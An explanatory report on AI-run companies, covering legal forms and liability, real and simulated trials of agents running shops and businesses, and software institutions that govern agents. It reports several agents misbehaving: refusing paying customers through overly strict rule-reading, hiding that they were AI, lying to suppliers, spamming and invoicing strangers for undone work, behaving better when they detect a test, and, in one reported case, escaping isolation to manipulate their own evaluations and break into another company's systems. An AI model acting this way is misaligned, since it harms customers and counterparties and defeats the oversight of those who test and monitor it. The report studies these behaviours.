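# AI organisations under institutional rules: how they could form, contract, compete, dissolve and be held to account

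## What is an AI organisation, and what rules would it need?

An AI organisation is a lasting arrangement of one or more AI agents that has its own resources, roles and rules and makes most of its decisions without people. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. A group of agents that controls a bank account and a customer list looks much like a firm. So far such organisations exist as software experiments and as small trial businesses that people own, but legislators have begun writing rules for them. Delaware, where a large share of American companies register, had a draft bill by June 2026 on companies that an AI agent manages (Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). Argentina's president sent his Senate a bill on AI-operated companies in the same year.

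### Agents, organisations and institutions

Definitions of an AI agent differ mostly over how much autonomy the word implies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment, and treats autonomy as a separate property that a developer can set higher or lower. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little power, while one that has a web browser and a code editor but asks before every step has a lot of power and very little autonomy. A business owner can therefore give an agent access to the company's bank account and still insist on approving each payment.

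People are giving AI agents looser instructions. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman: someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to work out for itself how to buy stock, set prices and deal with suppliers. They also cite OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development, which puts agents at stage three and "organizations", AI systems that can do the work of a whole organisation, at stage five.

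The standard starting point for thinking about rules for AI organisations is the economic historian Douglass North's (1993) Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, which describes institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. Institutions in this sense consist of formal rules such as laws, informal norms of behaviour, and some way of enforcing both. North warned that organisations adapt to whatever the rules reward, so if piracy is profitable, people will organise to commit it. Likewise, if the rules let an AI company keep the profit from a risky job and leave its customers with the losses, somebody will set up companies to do that.

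### Legal persons and limited liability

Suppose a woman opens a bakery. She forms a company and puts $30,000 of her savings into it, and the company signs the lease and buys the oven. The company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The company therefore owns the oven and is the landlord's tenant.

Two years later the bakery closes with $10,000 in the bank and debts of $50,000. The creditors share the $10,000 and get twenty cents on the dollar. They cannot take the owner's house unless she personally guaranteed a debt or committed fraud. This rule, called limited liability, means the owner can normally lose only what she put in. It also limits the claim of a passer-by who broke a leg on the bakery's icy step, even though she, unlike the landlord, had no chance to protect herself by asking for a deposit.

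Companies are the most familiar legal persons that are not human. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) sorts the reasons for creating such persons into practical ones, such as accountability and easier administration, and inherent ones, based on moral worth and autonomy. He finds that neither yet justifies making an AI system a legal person. No AI system has that status today, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). So when an AI agent manages a company, the company is the legal person, and the agent has no property or legal obligations of its own.

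### Three things that share the name

People use "AI organisation" and similar phrases for three things that raise different problems: populations of agents inside software, legally recognised companies that an AI manages, and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs).

Populations of agents inside software are the oldest of these. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) turns North's account into a design for computer systems called the "electronic institution". Agents enter it, take on roles, and interact only by sending the types of message their roles permit. The running example is a Spanish fish market. Sellers deliver their fish and buyers register before trading starts, bids follow the auction's protocol, and the auctioneer's declaration of a sale triggers the payment. Enforcement can be much tighter than in a court, since the program can refuse a bid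 from an unregistered buyer. But property is only what the program records, so agents could form a "firm", run up debts and go bankrupt without any legal effect.

A legal company managed by an AI has real customers and creditors. Delaware's draft calls its version an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It has an AI agent as manager and a single owner, called the member.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its funds and counts its votes through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Benedict (2025) explains in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* that these programs, called smart contracts, run automatically when specific conditions are met. Despite the word "autonomous", a DAO need not contain any AI, though Benedict reports that some DAO communities are trying out AI to screen proposals and allocate voting power. *Multi-Jurisdictional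 Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) describes a smart contract as fixed code with no will of its own, and adds that a DAO becomes a legal person, with its own assets, where a statute lets it register as one.

### How much people still decide

Feng and colleagues grade single agents by the role left to the user, and much the same scale works for companies. The user may be an operator who steers throughout, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for guidance, an approver, or an observer who can do little more than switch the agent off.

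At the low end, a firm uses AI tools but people make the decisions. Many firms now work this way. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmueller (2019) expected AI to assist and augment managers for some time before it replaced any. They thought full automation would probably come first in "self-driving subsidiaries", companies inside a larger group that each do one narrow job.

Firms can also move up the scale without anyone choosing an end point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at the leading AI developers. Agents first assist the research staff. As the agents improve, the tasks people still do become the bottleneck, and competition pushes the company to hand those over too. The process is complete when no human remains in the loop, and Pistillo and colleagues judge it to be moving fast.

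A more autonomous form is the company that people own and an AI manages. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that the startup Skyfall AI wants to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of it, and reduce human involvement over time. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a legal form for the same degree of autonomy, called a "proxy agency". This is a European limited company whose operations an AI directs while entities that people control remain formally liable. A founder in a hypothetical case in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives AI even more autonomy. He staffs his startup with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then exercises no oversight, though the agents still report to him.

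The entity at the top has no person in control. Lawyers have been thinking about such entities since well before the technology was plausible. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 story by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a widget maker named the Personless Corporation keeps running after its founders are no longer involved and ends up with no people in it. Benedict wrote in June 2025 that organisations capable of sophisticated operations on their own "aren't here yet". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and scales, lists full autonomy as a category with no working examples, though it relies on work from 2025 and agents have improved a lot since. The trial businesses of 2026 all have human owners.

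### The life of a translation business

Wren Translations is an invented company. Its owner, Ines, puts in $20,000 and appoints an AI agent as manager. The agent takes orders to translate product manuals, runs copies of a language model to do the translation, and sends the invoices.

**Forming.** Ines creates Wren by filing the papers to register it as a company. A firm has to register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts, which is partly why other businesses sign contracts with it. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent register. Who may create a company like Wren, and must the form name a human?

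**Getting money and computing power.** The $20,000 goes into an account in Wren's name, and the manager rents processors by the hour. Wren would lose its manager if the processors were cut off, because the manager runs on them, whereas a bakery that loses its flour supplier still has a baker. The rules have to specify who controls the account, how much money must stay in it to compensate people Wren might harm, and whether anyone is allowed or required to cut off the computing power.

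**Hiring a service.** Wren wins an order for the manual of a hospital infusion pump. The manager promises a freelance medical translator $4,000 to check the text, although Ines had told it to spend no more than $1,000 on any job. If a human employee had made this promise, whether it bound Wren would depend on the authority the employee had or appeared to have. Hadfield and Koh expect that test to be hard to apply to software, because an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" leaves it unclear what an agent may do.

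**Competing.** Orders pick up, and someone copies Wren's translating skill onto other machines. Whether Wren now has a competitor depends on the rules far more than on the technology. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, showed this with a small simulation. Sixteen software providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. The researchers ran the same scenario under three sets of rules:

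- The copy is a new supplier. It owns its skill, takes on tasks in its own right and keeps the payment. The run ended with 40 economic participants.
- The copy is licensed capacity. The original provider owns the skill and collects the money, while a temporary worker program with no account does the task and disappears. The run ended with 24 participants, plus 64 of these short-lived workers.
- The copy is a successor. It inherits the original's standing commitments but not its bank balance, and each new task is a duty that the whole family of copies shares. There were again 40 participants, sixteen of them successors.

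The technical record was identical in all three runs, including the completion times, but the runs differed in which parties existed, who owed the work and who got paid. Every task succeeded, so the simulation never tested the case creditors would care about most, in which a copy fails and someone has to be held responsible. In Wren's case, the rules must settle whether a copy is a competitor, a tool or a successor bound by Wren's promises.

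**Failing.** A rival undercuts Wren, and the manager responds by skipping the medical check on the next pump manual. The translation gives a wrong flow rate and a patient is badly hurt. The claim is for $600,000, and Wren has $6,000 left. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it caused. The rules determine whether Ines, the agent's developer, an insurer or the patient bears the other $594,000.

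**Winding up** a dissolved company means collecting its assets, paying its debts and handing over what is left. In Wren's case it also means returning customers' files and dealing with half-finished manuals. A company's managers could normally do much of this, but Wren's manager is what went wrong. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations pose no special shutdown problem, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. This is true of the company, which can no longer own property or sign contracts once it is dissolved and wound up, but dissolution alone does not switch off a copy of the manager on a rented server abroad. The rules therefore need to say who winds the company up and who has to switch off the software. Under Delaware's draft, applicants would have to submit a wind-down plan and a sworn statement that they can terminate the agent.

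### Why wages, reputation and prison may not work

Ordinary firms rely on their workers wanting to be paid, to be hired again and to stay out of prison. These safeguards are so familiar that company law hardly mentions them.

Most people would rather not work, so firms pay them, watch them and sometimes fire them. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can, at least in principle, design an agent's rewards so that it never shirks, which would remove a large cost of running a firm. But firms also lose a way to discipline workers, since docking the pay of software with no living expenses achieves nothing in itself. An agent that never shirks may also work towards the wrong goal, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can currently be sure what an AI agent is optimising for.

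Reputation has a different weakness. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a mathematical model of an agent that earns business through its record and can at any moment cheat, abandon its name and start again. The record has two parts, how good the ratings are and how much history stands behind them, and both bring in more work. In words, cheating pays when

*what the agent can grab now + the value of starting over − the cost of starting over > the value of carrying on honestly.*

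A good reputation therefore gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more of other people's money to take. If a new name is cheap and customers come back quickly, cheating is more profitable than staying honest. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits an agent forfeits if it cheats can restore discipline, but also make honest business more expensive. These results are theoretical, with some numerical runs, and fit anonymous blockchain markets better than a registered company with a known owner, such as Wren, whose customers could look up Ines.

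*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that "you cannot put an AI system in jail." Fines are also hard to impose on the right agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so a penalty may fall on the wrong one or on none. By their reckoning, starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

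Arbel and colleagues accept that punishing the people behind the agent will often be right, but they doubt that it is enough. The owner may be abroad, dead or broke. Even a careful owner cannot check every decision, because an agent that needed so much checking would be of little use. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only the people to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee, who was best placed to prevent it.

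Their own answer is to control agents through property. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the threat of losing a company's assets should restrain the agents that run the company. I think much of the later disagreement over AI-run companies is about whether this threat would work.

An agent may not respond predictably to the threat of a loss unless it has steady aims over time. Hadfield and Koh cite recent work that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences.

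Company law makes directors personally liable for bad oversight, but as Armour and Eidenmueller observe, a company with no human directors has nobody to hold to those duties. Wren does have a human owner, Ines, but limited liability caps her loss at her $20,000 unless the rules for AI-run companies make an exception. Fortune (2026) reports that Delaware's proposal would make exceptions for owners who fail to capitalise the company, or who use it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

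## How well can AI agents run a business today?

AI agents can already do most of the daily work of a small business, including choosing stock, setting prices and hiring staff. Outside simulations, they mostly lose money. The "AI-run" businesses tried so far also depend on people, because a company with human managers backs each one and pays for its mistakes.

### A shop in San Francisco

The best-known trial is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents on real tasks, signed a three-year lease and handed the project to an agent named Luna, with a corporate credit card and a $100,000 budget. SFist (2026) reports that the only conditions were to stay within the budget and turn a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model much less capable than the best models of late 2026. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*,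 Luna designed the shop, posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. The shop opened on April 1, 2026, but Luna had failed to schedule any staff for that day.

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent running the store, handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It says that in one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell art on consignment and changed the staff schedule. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, it asks "the Board", a group of advisers at Andon Labs. Because this is Luna's own account, it is weak evidence of how often people step in.

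Luna legally owns nothing, although it told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Andon Labs holds the lease and, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), is the staff's official employer. A supplier who believed Luna would be wrong about whom to sue for an unpaid bill. Some suppliers did not know they were dealing with software. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna did not volunteer to suppliers or job applicants that it was an AI, and admitted it only when pressed, for instance when an applicant asked it to turn on its camera.

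In August Luna decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. For weeks it did nothing. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, a manager at the company then reminded Luna that the policy existed, Luna recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, and a human team reviewed the decision before carrying it out. Andon Labs believes that no AI boss had fired a human before, but Luna only judged what to do about the lateness after a person had noticed the problem, and people carried out the dismissal.

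KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The balance instead fell from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews, and Andon Labs' chief executive blamed Luna's lenient management. The trading loss was smaller than that fall, because the same budget had to cover opening and stocking the shop. In mid-September the shop was still running at a loss, partly because of rent and wages, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs. Andon Labs adds that the management has improved with each better model, and it expects a profit eventually.

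Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona, and the café loses money too. According to the company's account of the first week's orders, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Then, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Mona seems to have a good deal of information about cafés in general but much less about the one it runs. Only after Mona has spent the money do the baristas, who can see the kitchen, catch the mistakes.

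### Vending machines, real and simulated

A vending machine is much easier to run than a shop because it has no staff and few products, but AI agents were bad at it until recently. Andon Labs put a machine in Anthropic's office for a trial called Project Vend, and the first agent gave goods away, turned down good deals and imagined that it had a body. In a later trial at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and ruined the business by spending it on things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Journalists also persuaded the kiosk agent to give away its stock. By the end of 2025, according to technews, the leading models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

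For finer comparisons, Andon Labs uses a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model can fail just by losing track of what it was doing.

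Scores on Vending-Bench have risen fast. Grok 4.3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, finished with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of the cheaper GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor did. GPT-6 Astra's total was about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs once calculated a good strategy would make in the year.

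These balances exclude the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting the fees shrinks Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380. An AI organisation has to pay for computing as a company pays wages, and a model that manages the business better may not earn enough extra to cover its higher fees.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

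The newest trial comes closest to the invented Wren Translations. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three current models launch five real businesses each. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that one of the businesses, a website named Translated by Tomorrow, made one sale and lost $104.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AI agents had 77 hours to think of a business, build it and find customers. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could start sub-agents. Andon Labs banned cold outreach, meaning unsolicited messages to strangers, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

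All fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won the ranking by hardly trading. It spent $65 per business on advertising and would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. According to Andon Labs, Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item on the trial, adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Fable would have better suited an owner who wanted a working business, because it did find customers, mostly for printed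 funeral programmes and for the energy-code reports that builders need to get permits.

Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,710. That is about $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, against about 4% for a typical business with human managers. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, nearly enough to cover the spending, not counting any extra cost of filling the additional orders. Andon Labs concludes that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. That looks fair for Fable but is harder to defend for the other two models.

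Five businesses per model is a small sample, and most human founders would also show a loss after three days. But the losses leave out computing fees, which Andon Labs did not publish. In a similar trial, Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that computing cost about $2,800, compared with $360 for everything the agents bought, and that the businesses had no revenue.

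The simulated and real rankings do not match well. Fable ranked twelfth on the vending simulation in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), yet it made eleven of the twelve real sales. An earlier version of Astra led the simulation, but the newer version made no real sales. One likely reason is that the simulation gives every model a machine in a fixed spot with customers already walking past, while the real businesses had to find their own customers, which they did worst.

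### How they treat other people

Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to make as much money as possible and did not ban cold outreach. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one user complained publicly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to invoicing strangers, billing them more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Almost every agent spent most of the trial asleep, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight.

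The same company had earlier given GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app to run for a day, with the instruction to grow the business "as much as possible, now". Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made several legitimate improvements to the code, then spent the rest of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It lied and sent spam during the trial, and gained five users but no revenue. Its balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

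Faisal reports nothing on this scale from the December trial. The ban on cold outreach may explain much of the difference, but the models were also newer, and nobody tested the same models with and without the ban. There were still a few lapses. Neon twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have. Fable refused to enter an invented birth date, on the grounds that it would be a false statement about identity.

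Lying is also profitable in the vending simulation. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier refused to lower the price. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. Grok wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and it refused most customer refunds. Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

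GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest score. So a model does not have to deceive anyone to do well at this game, and the dishonest ones were not simply better at business. But an agent that will invent a price history to save 35 cents on a can of soda is a poor candidate for negotiating without supervision. (The same tests looked for price-fixing, which belongs with the question of competition.)

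These findings may understate the problem, because models can detect when they are being tested. In the vending simulation, Fable 5.2 recalled the paper describing the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly correct, because Andon Labs does build dishonest and failing suppliers into the test.

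*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether agents cheat less when told they are being benchmarked. In a task with a tempting shortcut, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a clean record in a simulation will be weaker evidence of how an agent treats real customers, and buyers and regulators will have to rely more on records from actual trading.

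### What people still do

Andon Labs describes its shops as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). A lead agent acts as chief executive and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to sub-agents, while people do the physical work. The description seems about right for day-to-day operations but fits less well when a business is starting up or closing.

In the December trial, the agents did only part of the work of forming a business. They chose the idea, built the website and bought the advertising, but Andon Labs supplied their bank accounts, payment systems and starting money through a platform named Pion. Opening an account normally involves proving who you are and accepting the bank's terms, and agents tend to stall or cheat at these steps. Astra filed 21 requests for human help even though the rules allowed none. Neon got further on its own, partly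 by making up birth dates.

Luna has shown that an agent can recruit people, set their hours and judge their conduct, though it had memory lapses that a human manager would struggle to explain. But its employees have a contract with a human-run company, so nobody has had to find out whether they would be paid in full if their wages depended only on the agent's own budget.

Agents have also competed, but mainly in simulation. Andon Labs runs a version of the vending test in which several models operate machines at the same location and can undercut or trade with one another. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September. Andon Market competes with real gift shops, but it is under less pressure than its neighbours because its rent is paid however it performs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a visit in September when the shop had no customers.

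Failure is the least tested stage of running a business. In the vending simulation, an agent that cannot pay its fee drops out, and no creditor pursues the unpaid balance. When Qwen billed strangers for imaginary work, Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and shut down the accounts, so the recipients did not have to find out who was responsible. None of these trials required an agent to divide too little money among its creditors, or to refund customers after its budget had run out.

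That could change soon, because in September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, which lets outsiders hand a business to an agent with its own email, phone and bank access. The company concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues for building strong automatic monitoring first. Monitoring might catch a false invoice before it goes out, but it would not get a customer's money back once the agent had spent it.

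## How do agents form groups, trade and fail under rules written in software?

In the trial businesses, people at the testing companies opened the accounts, enforced the rules and dealt with failures. Since about 1980, computer scientists have tried to hand such jobs to software that decides which agent gets a task, what it may do and when it has to leave. The early agents were simple programs with narrow tasks, but their designers faced most of the choices that people building agents from language models face now.

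### Groups that form for one job

The best-known procedure is the contract net, which Smith designed for networks of computers that solve a problem together (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). A computer with a task to hand out announces the task, the conditions a bidder must meet and the deadline. Computers that could do the task send bids. The announcer compares the bids and awards the task to one bidder, which later reports the result. The winner can also split the task and announce the pieces, so a chain of subcontractors can form without anyone planning it and disappear when the work is done.

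Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, described this exchange as a negotiation. The computers were cooperating on the same problem, so none of them gained by exaggerating. Their bids described how suitable they were and included no price. Wren Translations, the invented company with an AI manager, could follow the same steps to find a medical translator. But its bidders would want the $4,000, so some would overstate their experience, and the contract net has no deposit or penalty to deter them.

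Later researchers worked on "virtual organisations", groups of independent agents or firms that combine for one job, look like a single supplier to the customer, and then disband. Suppose a hospital wants a manual in nine languages and Wren handles only two. Wren's manager finds partners, agrees with them who does what and for how much, replaces anyone who drops out, and ends the arrangement on delivery. In software, ending it can be as simple as deleting the roles. But if the hospital finds an error in the Polish text a month later, there is no organisation left to complain to unless the rules make one of the members responsible for handling complaints. Dissolving a company takes longer partly because the law has to deal with claims like the hospital's.

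### Rules that agents cannot break, and rules they can

Electronic institutions are software versions of institutions such as marketplaces and auction houses. As d'Inverno and colleagues describe them, agents written by different people can come and go at any time, and the institution has access only to their messages, not their inner workings. The designer divides the activity into "scenes", such as registration, auction and payment, and specifies how agents can move between them. Agents remain bound by their commitments even if they forget them, so a buyer that wins a box of fish and forgets about it still owes the money.

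Researchers built two programs to put this into practice. ISLANDER is an editor in which a designer draws the scenes, roles and permitted messages and checks the plan for mistakes. AMELI then runs the finished institution. It gives each agent a go-between called a governor, and agents can reach each other only through their governors. A governor passes on messages that fit its agent's role and the current scene, and blocks the rest.

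MOISE+ is a language for describing how a group of agents is organised. The designer lists the roles, breaks the group's goal into smaller goals, and states which roles may or must pursue each one. A description of Wren might say that every medical order needs a translator and a checker, and that the checker must compare the two texts before delivery.

Software can enforce some rules completely. It can block a manual from being sent out until the checker has approved it, just as a governor blocks an unauthorised bid. But it cannot force the checker to read carefully. An organisation can enforce rules about the quality of work only by detecting and penalising failures, so most organisations need both blocks and penalties.

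Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested how well the blocks hold up when the agents change. They built a simulated mining settlement with a ledger that checks every attempted act against the true state of the settlement and rejects invalid ones. They then disabled parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, killed some inhabitants in the middle of a job, fed inhabitants false testimony, and finally replaced all five with a language model. The ledger never accepted the same work twice. Inhabitants who trusted the false testimony wasted about 900 actions per run on it, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. When an inhabitant died, its unfinished duties stayed on the record. A company whose manager can crash or disappear would need a similar record.

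The language model claimed 2,581 times to have finished a job. All the claims were true, so they do not show whether the ledger would detect a false one from the model. Marsden and colleagues say they did not test a capable agent looking for a way round the rules.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how agents got around a restriction in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they discovered a channel for communicating and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

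Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, rely more on incentives. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents while they work, and prizes and sanctions are meant to make obedience the most profitable course. (A companion experiment applies the idea to agents that fix prices.)

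A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If an agent can gain $50 by cheating and the monitors catch one cheat in five, the fine has to be more than $250. An agent with only $100 cannot pay that, so the designer has to catch more than half of all cheats, take a larger deposit in advance, or block the act.

Penalties also need good evidence, or they fall on the wrong agent. The mining settlement had a tribunal that investigated collapses. In 107 of its verdicts the true cause was sabotage, and at first it blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of these. Marsden and colleagues then changed one rule, so that each new warning about a mine face also recorded the reading it replaced. A sudden overnight change now prompted a closer look for tool marks. With the same inhabitants, false accusations fell to 4 and correct verdicts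 rose from 35 to 75.

### A market in which agents go broke

Agents in the older designs can lose a contract or have a message blocked, but they seldom run out of money. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Harvard and MIT in which bad agents go broke and are removed.

All the agents in a group run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions. Each has a condition for waking up, a way of acting, a balance of play money and a fixed bid. At every step of a task, each agent looks at the work so far and judges whether its condition applies. Of the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid wins, with ties broken at random. The winner does the next piece of work and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The first winner pays the system instead, because no agent acted before it. The agent that acts last collects the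 reward if the task succeeds. Every agent also pays rent from time to time.

Suppose four agents have 10 coins each, a correct answer to a maths problem is worth 6 coins, and the rent is 1 coin. Two planners become active first. Planner A bids 2 and planner B bids 1, so A wins, pays 2 to the house and writes a plan. The executor then bids 3, pays it to planner A and does the calculation. Finally, the verifier bids 4, pays it to the executor, confirms the answer and collects the reward.

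| Agent | Start | Pays for its turn | Receives | Rent | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Planner B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Executor | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Verifier | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

If the answer had been wrong, the verifier would have received nothing and ended with 5 coins. The executor would have kept its payment, even if it had made the mistake. The executor suffers only over many tasks, as verifiers that accept bad work go broke and the surviving ones stay inactive when they encounter it, leaving no one to pay the executor.

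The system removes an agent when its balance drops below zero. Planner B never wins, so it would survive ten rent payments and be removed at the eleventh. The system replaces a removed agent with either a variation on the richest agent or a corrected version of a failed one. It sets the newcomer's bid slightly above its rivals' in the first auction it enters, so that it wins at least once and can be tested. The bid never changes after that, so an agent decides whether to compete but not how much to offer. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

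If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again, so the others lose no money. Payments are immediate, so no supplier is left waiting for its money. No such reset exists for a real company's creditors or for the patient injured by Wren's faulty manual.

Fixed bids might seem to make prices meaningless, but selection does some of the work of bargaining. An agent's average profit per win is what its work earns minus its bid. If it bids too much, it goes broke. If it bids well below what the work is worth, it grows rich and the system creates variations on it, which enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that, in the long run,

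*V − ε ≤ highest surviving bid ≤ V*

where *V* is what the best available agent could earn by acting in that situation, and *ε* is the most by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. The proof assumes that the same situations keep coming up with stable payoffs, and that good newcomers keep arriving. A set of maths problems can come close to this, but a translation business whose customers change every month probably can't.

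### How well the market worked

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute behind the project, reports that the groups tested so far have had 10 to 17 agents. In the headline result, a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 15.9% of competition maths problems correctly before training and 57.0% after it. Each agent could write only short passages, so none could have worked through a long solution alone. A single agent with the same model and no restrictions scored 51.9%.

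However, 57.0% was the best run. The average was 43.9%, well above the starting point but below the single agent's score. On this evidence, the market can turn weak agents into a much stronger group, but an owner who could use one unrestricted agent would usually have done better by doing so.

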